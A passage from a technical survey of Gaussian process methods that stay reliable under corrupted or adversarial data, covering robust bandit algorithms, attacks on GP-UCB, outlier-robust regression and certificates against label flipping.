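R = Σ (f(x∗) − f(xₜ))

where x∗ is now the best input and xₜ is the input of measurement t. Regret adds up how far each choice falls short of the best one, using true values. If it grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall tends to zero. In the example it grows by 0.5 with every measurement.

### The variance limits the damage

With fixed hyperparameters, the corruption changes the posterior mean at x by Σ aᵢ(x)cᵢ, where the aᵢ are the prediction weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most √(Σ aᵢ²) times √(Σ cᵢ²), and the second factor is at most C.

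The posterior variance controls the first factor. Under the model, v(x) is the expected squared error of the prediction Σ aᵢyᵢ, which has two independent sources:

v(x) = Var[f(x) − Σ aᵢ f(xᵢ)] + s² Σ aᵢ²

The second term comes from measurement noise. The first cannot be negative, so s² Σ aᵢ² is at most v(x). Writing μ̃ for the mean computed from the corrupted values gives

|μ̃(x) − μ(x)| ≤ C σ(x) / s

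Bogunovic and colleagues prove this inequality by a longer route through the kernel's feature space. In the three-point example, changing the middle value from 1 to 100 gives C = 99. At input 1, the bound is then 88.7 and the prediction shifts by 79.4. The bound is much looser far from the data, and at input 4 it is about 309 while the prediction shifts by 10.9.

The variance does not depend on the recorded values, so an attacker who changes them cannot distort this bound unless the user refits the hyperparameters to the corrupted data.

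### Widening the intervals

Because of this inequality, a learner who knows C can defend itself by replacing β with β + C/s, so that the interval covers the true value whatever the attacker does. In the two-input example, the upper limit at A becomes 1.69 after the false measurement, which is above the true value of 1. The algorithm measures B 15 times, until the upper limit there falls below 1.69, and then returns to A.

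The regret bound follows because the algorithm measures the input with the highest upper limit, which must be at least f(x∗). The true value at that input is at least its lower limit, so the shortfall is at most the width of the interval, 2(β + C/s)σ(xₜ). With s = 1, the standard deviations at the measured inputs add up to at most 2√(Tγ), where γ, the maximum information gain, is the most that T measurements can reveal about the function. For smooth kernels, γ grows slowly with T. The corruption therefore adds a term of order C√(Tγ) to the regret.

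Assuming a larger noise variance also helps, but it changes predictions from clean data too. In the three-point example, raising s² from 0.1 to 1 cuts the shift caused by the value of 100 from 79.4 to 39.2 and lowers the clean-data prediction from 0.996 to 0.74.

A learner who sets C, the assumed limit on total corruption, too low loses the guarantee, and one who sets it too high wastes measurements even when nobody attacks. Bogunovic and colleagues address the second problem by running two copies of the algorithm. The slow copy makes each measurement with probability 1/C, and the fast copy makes the rest. The attacker must choose a change before the random draw, so the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average, however large C is, and its confidence intervals need only modest widening. The fast copy assumes clean data but avoids inputs that the slow copy has ruled out. If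 the two copies' intervals contradict each other, the algorithm switches permanently to a version with intervals widened to allow for all of C. The regret is within a constant factor of the usual bound without an attack, and roughly C times as large with one.

A third version requires no knowledge of C. It uses about log₂T copies, each running half as often as the one before. Copies that run rarely enough receive little corruption, and the algorithm does not have to identify them. The regret bound is nearly the same as for two copies.

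### Repeating measurements

The widened interval is often far wider than necessary when the algorithm measures the same input many times. Suppose it measures one isolated input 99 times, with s = 1 and C = 10. The posterior standard deviation is 0.1, so the widened interval allows for a shift of 1. But each recorded value has a weight of 0.01, so the largest possible shift is 0.1.

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, designed an algorithm to exploit this. It works in phases of increasing length:

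1. Choose a small set of inputs where the posterior variance is high, updating the variance only occasionally so that the same inputs come up repeatedly.
2. Measure each chosen input many times.
3. Compute the posterior from this phase's data alone, and discard every input whose upper limit lies below the highest lower limit.

Step 1 uses only the variance, so false values cannot influence where the algorithm measures within a phase. They can only affect which inputs it keeps for the next phase.

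Before computing the posterior mean, the algorithm averages the values recorded at each input. This does not change the mean, since measurements at the same input have equal weight, but it gives a tighter bound on the shift. With s = 1, the bound is C√u σ(x)/m, where u is the number of measurements in the phase and m is the smallest number of measurements at any one input. In the example with 99 measurements, the bound is 0.1 instead of 1.

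The corruption term in the regret becomes Cγ^(3/2), which no longer contains √T. The learner must know C, but the attacker is stronger than the one in 2020 because it sees each chosen input before deciding how to change the observed value.

### How much regret is unavoidable?

No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to C. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this with two functions that take values between −1 and 1, chosen so that any input within ½ of one function's maximum is at least ½ below the other's. The attacker makes every value zero for the first C measurements. The learner cannot tell during these measurements which function is the true one, so its choices must be poor for at least one of them.

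If sensors or users keep sending false data, so that a fixed fraction of the measurements is wrong by a fixed amount, the total corruption C grows in proportion to the number of measurements T. In the worst case, the regret does too, and the learner never settles on the best input. The guarantees are therefore useful only when C is small compared with T.

*On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2020) gave the first lower bound that depends jointly on C and T. The table compares it with the two upper bounds for the squared exponential kernel. It lists the factor that multiplies C after 50,000 measurements and omits the unknown constants, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

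| Input dimensions | Lower bound | Widened intervals (2020) | Phased elimination (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 735 | 36 |
| 2 | 11 | 2,420 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 36 | 7,960 | 45,100 |

The 2022 bound contains only powers of log T, so it is better for any number of dimensions once T is large enough, but with three inputs, 50,000 measurements are not enough. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the corruption term still contains a power of T. With two inputs and the common smoothness setting of 5/2, this term grows as T^0.43 under the 2022 bound and T^0.64 under the 2020 bound, and a gap to the lower bound remains.

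The results also depend on whether the attacker sees the chosen input before corrupting the observation. Bogunovic and colleagues cite 2021 work by Kirschner and Krause in which the corruption was bounded in every round but could not depend on the chosen input. Regret still grew more slowly than T, even though the total corruption was proportional to T. An attacker who sees the input first could defeat the two-copy algorithm of 2020 by using their whole corruption budget on the slow copy's measurements.

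Theory has gone further for linear functions, which correspond to a linear kernel. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) showed that the achievable regret depends on whether the attacker acts before or after seeing the learner's choice. It left open whether regret of order d√T + dC, where d is the number of features, is possible when an adversary also chooses the rewards themselves from round to round. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) settled the question with an algorithm that achieves this rate against attackers who see the choice first, provided that the learner knows C. Earlier algorithms divide a reward by the probability of choosing that option, so an attacker could wait until the learner chose an option with a 1 per cent probability and have each unit of corruption count a hundredfold. The new estimator avoids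 this division, and the regret's dependence on C matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Another 2026 study, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, addresses both deliberate corruption and heavy-tailed noise. This combination is realistic because a system under attack can also have faulty sensors. Like the other two, this study concerns linear functions.

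### Attacks on GP-UCB

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2021) studies attacks that aim to keep the algorithm measuring inside a chosen target region. The attacker lowers the values recorded outside the region, so that the altered function has its maximum inside, and leaves values inside the region unchanged. Once the algorithm has moved into the region, the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any more observations.

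An attacker therefore needs little corruption to mislead a good optimiser. Suppose an algorithm normally makes at most N clearly suboptimal measurements before it settles near the maximum. Under attack, it makes at most N measurements outside the target region before settling there. If each requires a change of at most b, the total corruption is at most bN. For sufficiently smooth functions, N grows slowly with T for GP-UCB and does not grow at all for a related elimination algorithm. The proof requires the altered function to be about as smooth as the original, which is difficult to arrange if the true function keeps rising beyond the edge of the target region.

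Han and Scarlett tested several attacks on functions with up to six inputs, including two robot-pushing tasks, over 100 or 250 optimisation steps. The clipping attack caps all values outside the target region at slightly below the best value inside it. It performed consistently well but requires knowledge of the function. Aggressive subtraction lowers every value outside the region by the same amount. It usually needed more corruption than clipping but worked without knowledge of the function. On most functions, at least one attack succeeded with total corruption no greater than about the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. Attacks that made small changes could use a lot of corruption and still fail, because GP-UCB kept sampling outside the target region and the attacker had to keep corrupting the observations there.

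Smoother kernels were easier to attack, since they lead the algorithm to explore less. Learning the kernel's settings during the search made little difference overall. Wider intervals and a larger assumed noise variance made attacks only modestly harder. However, Han and Scarlett widened the intervals much less than the theory requires. They added a constant of up to 8 under a square root, which after 100 steps raises the multiplier only from 1.6 to 3.3. The guarantee for C = 8 would add at least 8 to the multiplier itself when s is 1 or less.

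In the 2022 study, Bogunovic and colleagues tested both robust algorithms against five attacks, including clipping and aggressive subtraction, with 50,000 measurements and budgets of 50 and 100. Ordinary GP-UCB's regret grew steadily under four of the attacks on a synthetic function and under two on a robot-pushing task. The widened-interval and phased-elimination algorithms withstood all five. The older widened-interval algorithm generally had lower regret despite its weaker guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that its analysis may be loose, or that large constants hide the newer algorithm's advantage. They also found the theoretical widening too cautious and used much narrower intervals in the tests, so the theorems do not cover the versions tested.

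*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who shifts the input where the learner measures. The learner then adds the shifted input and its measured value to the dataset, so the data remain correct apart from ordinary noise. The learner must choose inputs that still reach a required value after a shift, which makes the problem closer to evasion than to poisoning.

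### Accidental errors during a search

Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, address outliers caused by failed experiments, software bugs and copying errors. As in the earlier *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood*, they use a Student-t fit to identify outliers and then fit a standard GP to the other points. They remove points outside the central part of the predicted distribution, but each check reclassifies the whole dataset, so a good point rejected early can return.

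In sequential learning, an algorithm that wrongly removes its latest measurement will probably choose the same input again, because it has gained no information, and may remove that value too. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues therefore wait ten iterations before first checking for points to remove, and usually check only every second iteration after that. If a check flags more than half the points, they keep all of them.

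Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tested their method on random functions of eight variables with 10 and 20 per cent outliers. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation got stuck, while their method came close to the results without outliers. Using Student-t noise throughout, without removing outliers, often gave worse results. The Laplace approximation was stable, but expectation propagation, which Jylänki and colleagues had favoured for ordinary regression, often failed to converge or converged to a wrong answer, probably because there were so few data. When tuning a neural network on MNIST, the method beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation even with no added outliers. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues think stopping training early had already produced some misleading scores.

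Altamirano and colleagues later used a GP with bounded influence for the same purpose. Martinez-Cantin and colleagues give no regret bound, and their outliers are random, uncoordinated failures. The clipping and aggressive subtraction attacks lower values consistently across most of the input space, so a Student-t model might well fit the false values as the function's true shape. In their tests, Han and Scarlett found that assuming more noise worked better against attacks confined to a few small areas, which a model can more easily treat as noise.

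### When some participants send false predictions

In federated learning, participants keep their own data and share only model results with a central server, often to protect privacy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhu (2025), in *Byzantine-resilient federated online learning for Gaussian process regression*, extend a method they first presented in 2022. The method assumes that less than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything to the server, but it does not require knowing which ones they are.

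Each participant predicts the function at agreed test inputs, using a GP conditioned on only the nearest point in its own growing dataset. It sends the server a mean and a variance for each test input. The server drops equal fractions of the highest and lowest means, then does the same with the variances. It combines the remaining predictions with a product of experts, which multiplies their Gaussian densities and so gives more weight to predictions with small variances. Without this trimming of the variances, a participant could dominate the result by falsely reporting a tiny variance.

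Suppose that seven honest participants report means of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, two others report 100, and all the variances are equal. Dropping the two lowest and two highest means leaves an average of 1.04, compared with 0.99 for the honest participants alone. If the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are false participants, every remaining mean lies within the honest range. False participants can still bias the result by reporting values near the edge of that range.

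Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the prediction error that increases with the number of Byzantine participants and with the number reporting extreme values. They also prove upper and lower bounds on the predictive variance. The 2025 version adds a step in which each honest participant compares the server's prediction with its own at every test input and keeps the better one. They quantify how much this improves on a participant learning alone. They assume that nobody tampers with messages between the participants and the server.

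## Limiting the influence of each observation, 2023 to 2026

Robust and conjugate GP regression, which Altamirano and colleagues first posted in 2023, keeps the Gaussian noise model but changes how the data update the prior. "Conjugate" means that a Gaussian prior still gives a Gaussian posterior. The method has exact formulas, which Student-t noise rules out, and it keeps the data points that a filter would delete.

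### A different way of updating

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the same as multiplying it by exp(−loss), where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For Gaussian noise this loss grows with the square of the error, so one bad value can dominate. Generalised Bayesian updating puts another loss L in its place:

p(f | data) ∝ p(f) exp(−Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)))

The usual argument for Bayes' rule assumes that the model is right. If the noise is known to be non-Gaussian, a different loss may work better.

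Altamirano and colleagues take their loss from score matching. The score is the slope of the log density with respect to the recorded value, which for Gaussian noise is (f(x) − y)/s². Score matching looks for the function whose scores are closest, in average squared difference, to those of the distribution that really produced the data. Nobody knows the true scores, but integration by parts removes them from the formula. Altamirano and colleagues also multiply each difference by a weight w, which is small for implausible values. The loss for one point is then

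L = w²(f − y)²/s⁴ + 2 ∂/∂y [w²(f − y)/s²]

The weight depends on the recorded value y but not on f, so the loss is quadratic in f and the posterior stays Gaussian. The Huber loss is not quadratic everywhere and lacks this property. The drawback is that the weight cannot depend on how far a value lies from the fitted curve. It has to compare the value with something fixed in advance, and Altamirano and colleagues use the prior mean m(x):

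w² = (s²/2) / (1 + (y − m(x))²/c²)

The threshold c sets the distance from the prior mean at which a value starts to look suspicious. With this weight, the posterior is that of a standard GP with two changes. The noise variance of point i becomes

s² (1 + (yᵢ − m(xᵢ))²/c²)

and the recorded value yᵢ becomes

yᵢ + 2s²(yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / (c² + (yᵢ − m(xᵢ))²)

The second change moves values away from the prior mean by at most s²/c. Altamirano and colleagues' proposition and proof give this direction, although they elsewhere describe the change as shrinkage towards that mean. Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, derive a similar rule for tracking systems over time and find the same direction. As c grows, both changes vanish and the method becomes a standard GP.

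### One bad value again

Suppose the recorded values in the three-point example are 1, 100 and 1, the prior mean is 0 and c = 2. The noise variance becomes 0.1 × (1 + 10,000/4) = 250.1 for the middle point and 0.125 for the other two. The prediction at input 1 is 1.17, compared with 80.4 for the standard GP.

The table varies the middle value and repeats the earlier results for the other two models.

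| Middle recorded value | Gaussian noise | Student-t noise | Robust conjugate GP, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 3.2 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 8.21 | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 80.4 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 802,000 | 0.997 | 1.00 |

The robust GP discounts large errors more slowly than Student-t noise does, but it needs only one matrix calculation. The prediction stays between −1.30 and 2.48 whatever value an attacker gives the middle observation. The most harmful values are about −3.5 and 5.6, which are far less conspicuous than 100.

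The value of 100 also changes the posterior variance at input 1, to 0.416, almost exactly what the two outer points would give alone. The standard GP's variance there is 0.080 with or without the error.

The robust GP compares each observation with the prior mean rather than with its neighbours, so false values don't gain influence by being similar to each other. When input 1 has three correct values of 1 and two false values of 100, the robust GP predicts 1.11. Repeated leave-one-out deletion failed in this case.

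### The posterior influence function

To show that this protection holds in general, Altamirano and colleagues measure how much one false value changes the whole posterior. Let D′ be the dataset D with one recorded value replaced. The posterior influence function is

PIF = KL( p(f | D) ‖ p(f | D′) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Christmann and Steinwart's influence function measured the change in the fitted curve. This one also counts changes in the uncertainty.

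For a standard GP the covariance is the same under D and D′, so only the shift in the mean matters. If Δ is the error in value i, the result simplifies to

PIF = ½ aᵢ(xᵢ) (Δ/s)²

where aᵢ(xᵢ) is the weight of the point in its own prediction. The influence therefore grows with the square of the corruption. In the example the weight is 0.802, so recording 100 instead of 1 gives about 39,300, and recording one million gives about four trillion.

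For the robust GP, Altamirano and colleagues prove that the influence stays below a fixed limit if w and yw² are both bounded. The second condition requires w² to shrink at least as fast as 1/|y|, and the weight above meets it because it shrinks like 1/y². A GP whose noise variance depends only on the input cannot meet the second condition, so it is not robust in this sense.

In the example, with c = 2, the robust GP's influence is 0.37 for a recorded value of 100. It tends to 0.35 as the error grows, mostly because the model has lost the information in the middle point and become less certain. The influence is therefore limited, but a moderate error can still do considerable damage, since the influence peaks at about 16 for a recorded value near −2.

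The theorem covers one false value with the hyperparameters fixed. Where the fitted curve is near the prior mean, a false value shifts it most when that value lies about c from the mean. An attacker who can corrupt several values would therefore choose moderate errors, all in the same direction.

### Benchmarks

Altamirano and colleagues compared four methods on a synthetic function and on data for Boston house prices, building energy needs and yacht hydrodynamics. They corrupted 10 per cent of the observations and averaged the results over 50 train-test splits. The false values were clustered, shifted in one direction, or shifted up or down at random. The table gives the mean absolute error.

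| False values | Dataset | Standard GP | Robust conjugate GP | Student-t noise | Mixture noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | Synthetic | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Clustered | Boston | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Clustered | Energy | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Clustered | Yacht | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| One direction | Synthetic | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| One direction | Boston | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
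| One direction | Energy | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| One direction | Yacht | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Both directions | Synthetic | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Both directions | Boston | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Both directions | Energy | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Both directions | Yacht | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The robust GP beat the standard GP in all 12 comparisons and Student-t noise in eight. It did best with clustered false values, although the gain on Yacht varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Student-t noise and the mixture assume that errors are symmetric, so they are less suited to errors in one direction. When the errors went in both directions, Student-t noise was clearly better than the robust GP on Boston and Yacht, and on Boston the robust GP barely improved on the standard GP. On uncorrupted data, the robust GP was as accurate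 as the standard GP on all four datasets.

The robust GP was also much faster than the other robust methods. Training on the Boston dataset took 5.1 seconds, compared with 16.7 for the mixture and 30.7 for Student-t noise, though the standard GP took 1.9. In Bayesian optimisation with 20 per cent of measurements corrupted, the robust GP matched the regret of a Student-t model and ran orders of magnitude faster.

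### Dependence on the prior mean

The method's weakness is that it treats correct values far from the prior mean as outliers. If all three recorded values in the example are 10 and correct, a standard GP predicts 9.96 at input 1. The robust GP with c = 2 and a prior mean of 0 gives all three less weight and predicts 4.85.

Raising c to 10 brings this prediction back to 9.73, but the prediction from the values 1, 100 and 1 rises from 1.17 to 4.80. Altamirano and colleagues suggest setting c to the 95th percentile of the distances between the recorded values and the prior mean, which assumes that 5 per cent of the values are outliers. With only three points, that percentile is close to the false value, and setting c = 100 gives a prediction of 67. The protection therefore almost disappears when the true share of outliers is well above the assumed share.

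Stock market data show the same problem on a larger scale. On 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the Dow Jones index dropped sharply but soon recovered. In *Robust Gaussian Processes via Relevance Pursuit* (2024), Ament, Santorella and colleagues first trained the robust GP on that day alone. It gave the crash almost no weight, but it also gave low weight to the first prices of the morning because they were far from the daily average. They then added the previous day's prices, which put the crash close to the middle of the data. As a result, the crash prices received the highest weights, and the robust GP did worse than a standard one.

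The hyperparameters are also harder to choose, because exp(−loss) is not a probability density for the recorded values and so there is no true marginal likelihood to maximise. Altamirano and colleagues instead choose the length-scale and noise variance that best predict each value from the others. They do not choose c this way, because doing so tends to raise c until the model fits the outliers. The method also gives no posterior distribution over the kernel's hyperparameters.

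### Judging each value against a forecast

Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes*, criticise the original method because it depends on the prior mean, gives unreliable uncertainty estimates and requires c to be chosen by hand. In one of their tests, the recommended rule for choosing c gave a poor value even though they supplied the true share of outliers.

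Laplante and colleagues' remedy uses the order of the data in time. A Kalman filter predicts each new observation from the earlier ones before taking it into account. They centre the weight on this forecast instead of the prior mean and set c to the forecast's standard deviation, so a value counts as suspicious if it is surprising given the earlier ones. A single false value then has only a bounded influence on the posterior. For a fixed set of locations, computing time grows linearly with the number of time steps.

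Laplante and colleagues also change how the hyperparameters are fitted. The earlier criterion sums the log densities of held-out values. An outlier's log density can fall without limit, so the fitted hyperparameters may undo the protection against outliers. Their criterion multiplies each term by the weight of its observation.

On the two-day stock data, the new version ignored the crash. Another test simulated a crash in 46,800 index futures prices. The new version's error on nearby correct prices was 0.145, compared with 0.54 for the non-robust version and between 0.15 and 0.17 for three Student-t methods. A full run took 9.4 seconds, compared with 8.0 for the non-robust version and about 29 for the Student-t methods. Two of the Student-t methods gave somewhat better predictive densities and the third gave clearly better ones, so the new version's main advantage over them was speed.

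One test used monthly temperatures at 571 British locations, with false readings at neighbouring locations in November 2023. The robust model's error was 1.19 for November and 1.38 for the December forecast, compared with 3.30 and 3.84 for the standard model. The false readings also worsened the standard model's estimates for October, because smoothing carries information backwards in time.

If a filter centres on a forecast that has gone wrong, correct observations look like outliers and the filter discounts the data it needs to recover. Reimann and Reich found this kind of trade-off between robustness and stability in their tests on target tracking and simulated chaotic systems. A slowly drifting sensor could also shift the forecast gradually, because each new reading would look plausible.

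### Errors that spread between outputs

Some GPs predict several related quantities together, such as the responses of different cancer cells to a drug. A false value for one quantity can distort the predictions for the others. Suppose two quantities have a prior correlation of 0.9 and one observation each at the same input, with a noise variance of 0.1. If both recorded values are 1, the prediction for the second quantity is 0.95. If the first is recorded as 100, the prediction for the second rises to 23.2, although its own observation is correct.

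Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, extend the weighted loss to this case and prove that an extreme value in any one output has a limited effect on every output. With the weight function above and c = 2, the prediction for the second output is 0.96. They also let the weight of a value depend on how plausible it is given the other outputs. They report accuracy similar to that of earlier robust multi-output methods in a fraction of the computing time. The time still grows with the cube of the product of the number of observations and the number of outputs, as it does for an ordinary multi-output GP.

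### Learning which points to distrust

The value of 100 is easy to recognise because it lies far outside the normal range. A faulty sensor may also report a value that is within the normal range but wrong for its location, and a weight based on the prior mean cannot detect this. Ament and colleagues designed relevance pursuit for such errors. It gives point i a noise variance of s² + ρᵢ and keeps most of the extra variances ρᵢ at zero.

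If everything else is fixed, the best ρᵢ has an exact formula. It is the squared leave-one-out residual minus the leave-one-out variance, or zero if that difference is negative. For the value of 100 this is about 9,800, as in Tang and colleagues' method. But if every point may have extra variance, as in that method, ordinary noise earns it for many of them. Relevance pursuit therefore adds the extra variances gradually:

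1. Start with every ρᵢ at zero and fit the model.
2. For each point, calculate how much its best ρᵢ would raise the marginal likelihood.
3. Allow extra variance for the points with the largest gains, for example 5 per cent of the data at a time, and refit.
4. Repeat up to a chosen limit, then select the version that best combines a high marginal likelihood with few outliers.

The algorithm never deletes a point. If a point's value looks normal once other points have received extra variance, its own extra variance can return to zero, so early mistakes do less harm than in trimming.

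Ament and colleagues prove that a closely related greedy search achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible gain in marginal likelihood. They rewrite the variances so that the problem becomes convex, and assume that the other hyperparameters are fixed and the recorded values are not too large. They also assume that the training points are only weakly related, so that the off-diagonal entries in each row of the kernel matrix add up to less than half the diagonal entry. In the three-point example, the off-diagonal entries in the middle row add up to 1.21 and the diagonal entry is 1.1, so the guarantee does not apply. This restriction is awkward because a model can detect a false value only if neighbouring points help predict it.

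The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. When Ament and colleagues drew the errors from a Student-t distribution, relevance pursuit did at least as well as a GP with Student-t noise until more than 40 per cent of the values were corrupted. It also did best in Bayesian optimisation of a six-dimensional test function when 10 per cent of the values were false but within the function's normal range. However, a simple transformation of the recorded values worked better for tuning an image classifier. Ament and colleagues also expect other methods to do better when the noise depends on location.

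*Mind the Jumps* (2025) fits a separate small GP around each test input and lets up to half of the recorded values used in each fit carry an arbitrary shift, so the local majority still determines what counts as normal. It is meant for functions with sudden jumps, where correct points on the far side of a jump behave like outliers. Predicting at one test input takes about half a second, even with hundreds of input dimensions.

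*Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (Majal and Chughtai, August 2026) proposed a model that learns how much weight to give each observation. The model divides each observation's noise variance by an unknown factor, which either equals 1, for an ordinary observation, or comes from a gamma distribution. Using the gamma distribution alone would produce Student-t noise. The algorithm alternates between estimating the function, the factors and the hyperparameters. It measures each residual from the current fit, so a poor prior mean matters less.

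In a synthetic test with one-sided errors, 100 training points and up to 80 per cent false values, the model had the lowest error at most contamination levels. It also did clearly better than the alternatives on air quality data with mostly one-sided errors, and about as well as other robust models on building data with symmetric errors. Fitting 1,000 points took 336 seconds, compared with 124 for a GP with Student-t noise, 63 for the robust conjugate GP and 15 for a standard GP. The robust conjugate GP was therefore the fastest of these robust models, though it took about four times as long as a standard GP.

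### Calibrated predictions are a different goal

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, which Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026) posted in October, changes the update in another way. A Bayesian posterior can be defined as the distribution Q over functions that minimises

−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | f) Q(df) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

Lau and colleagues move the logarithm outside the average:

−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | f) Q(df) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

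The first formula scores each function separately and averages the scores, while the second averages the functions' predictions and scores the result. Suppose that half of the values recorded at some input are −1 and half are 1, with an assumed noise variance of 0.1. A single function through 0 has an average log density of −4.8. An equal mixture of two functions, one through −1 and one through 1, scores −9.8 under the first formula and −0.5 under the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating therefore favours the function through 0, where there are no data, while the new method keeps the functions through −1 and 1.

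Although Q is a distribution over whole functions, Lau and colleagues prove that it is enough to optimise the joint distribution of the function's values at the training inputs. They approximate that distribution with a set of samples. In their experiments, the method's predictions were better calibrated than those of standard GPs when the model was wrong.

Describing the recorded data well is a different goal from ignoring false data. If 10 per cent of the recorded values are false, a distribution that meets the first goal should include them. That suits a user who wants to predict a faulty sensor's next reading, but not one who wants to know the true temperature.

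### Flipped labels get full weight

None of these methods was designed for class labels, and the robust conjugate GP gives them no protection. Code the classes as +1 and −1, treat the labels as regression values and use a prior mean of 0. Every label, right or wrong, is then at distance 1 from the prior mean, so every point has the same noise variance,

s² (1 + 1/c²)

The other correction multiplies every label by 1 + 2s²/(c² + 1), so for any c the method is a standard GP with a larger noise variance and scaled-up labels. With labels 1, −1 and 1 and c = 2, it predicts −0.57 at the middle input, while the standard GP predicts −0.61. If the middle label should have been +1, both predictions give the wrong class.

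The robust GP still has bounded influence here, but the influence on the standard GP is also limited, even though its formula is unbounded, because the error in a flipped label is always 2. Flipping the middle label has an influence of 16.0 on the standard GP and 13.3 on the robust one.

Choosing another constant prior mean does not solve the problem. If 90 per cent of the labels are +1 and the prior mean is set to their average, 0.8, every −1 lies further from the mean than every +1. With c = 2, the noise variance is multiplied by 1.81 for a −1 and by 1.01 for a +1. Correct labels from the smaller class therefore lose as much weight as false −1 labels, while a −1 that an attacker has flipped to +1 keeps almost all its weight.

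Centring on a forecast helps a little. If the labels 1, −1 and 1 arrive in that order, the flipped label gets a noise variance of 0.41 under Laplante and colleagues' rule. But it also lowers the next forecast, so the correct third label is about as far from its forecast and gets 0.45. The final prediction at the middle input is −0.18, which is still the wrong class. Laplante and colleagues leave an extension to classification for future work.

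Relevance pursuit does better on this example because it compares each label with its neighbours. Giving the middle label extra variance raises the log marginal likelihood by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for either outer label. If the algorithm treats one label as an outlier, it chooses the middle one, and the prediction becomes 0.78, which gives the right class. But if all three true labels are +1 and an attacker flips the two outer ones, the algorithm again chooses the middle label as the outlier, although it is now the only correct one.

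## Certificates against flipped labels, 2020 to 2026

A certificate against label flipping consists of a number r and a proof that flipping any set of r or fewer training labels would not change the predicted class at a given test input. The attacks on support vector machines (SVMs) described earlier cannot provide this guarantee, because they find damaging label flips without ruling out worse ones.

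### What a certificate proves

In the earlier example with 15 equally weighted labels, all +1, an attacker needs eight flips to change the class, so an exact certificate guarantees the prediction against up to seven. A conservative certificate might guarantee it against only three, which is true but understates the robustness. When a conservative method cannot certify a fourth flip, the prediction may be fragile, or the proof may be too weak to show that it is robust. Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that conservative certificates are therefore a poor way to compare models, since they can be tighter for one model than for another.

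The user can compute a certificate from labels that may already contain errors. If changing up to r of the recorded labels cannot alter the prediction, and at most r of them are wrong, then the correct labels would have given the same prediction. But the user cannot tell from the certificate how many labels are wrong. Suppose an attacker has flipped five of the 15 labels, leaving ten +1s and five −1s. The predicted class is still right, and the certificate is two flips. If the attacker has flipped ten, the counts are reversed and the predicted class is wrong, but the certificate is still two flips. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed limit on the number of wrong labels, which the user has to justify in some other way.

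A certified prediction can be wrong even when the training labels are clean, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of flips. The proof does not depend on the attacker's motive. *MIBP-Cert* (2024), which bounds all the parameters that training on altered data could produce, notes that the alterations can equally be measurement errors.

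Certifying predictions one at a time is much more pessimistic than certifying a test set jointly. In the three-point example, all labels are +1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the sign of the GP mean gives the class. Flipping the label at any of the inputs 0, 1 and 2 changes the predicted class at that input, so none of the three predictions can be certified against even one flip. But no single flip changes more than one prediction, so at least two of the three stay the same after any single flip.

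A sample-wise certificate assumes the attacker can choose a different set of label flips for each test input, while a collective certificate assumes one set for all of them. The collective version suits a model that is trained once and an attacker who wants to damage its predictions overall. It shows how many predictions survive the attack but not which ones, so it does not guarantee that a particular person's loan or parole decision would stay the same.

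### Smoothing and voting

The first certificates for individual predictions against poisoning came from Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier is defined by an imaginary experiment: flip every training label independently with probability q, train a model, record its prediction, and repeat. The final prediction is the class that wins most often. Let p be the share of these trials that it wins. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly alters the probability of each random relabelling, so a class that wins by a wide margin must still win afterwards. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this holds for up to r flips if

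r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

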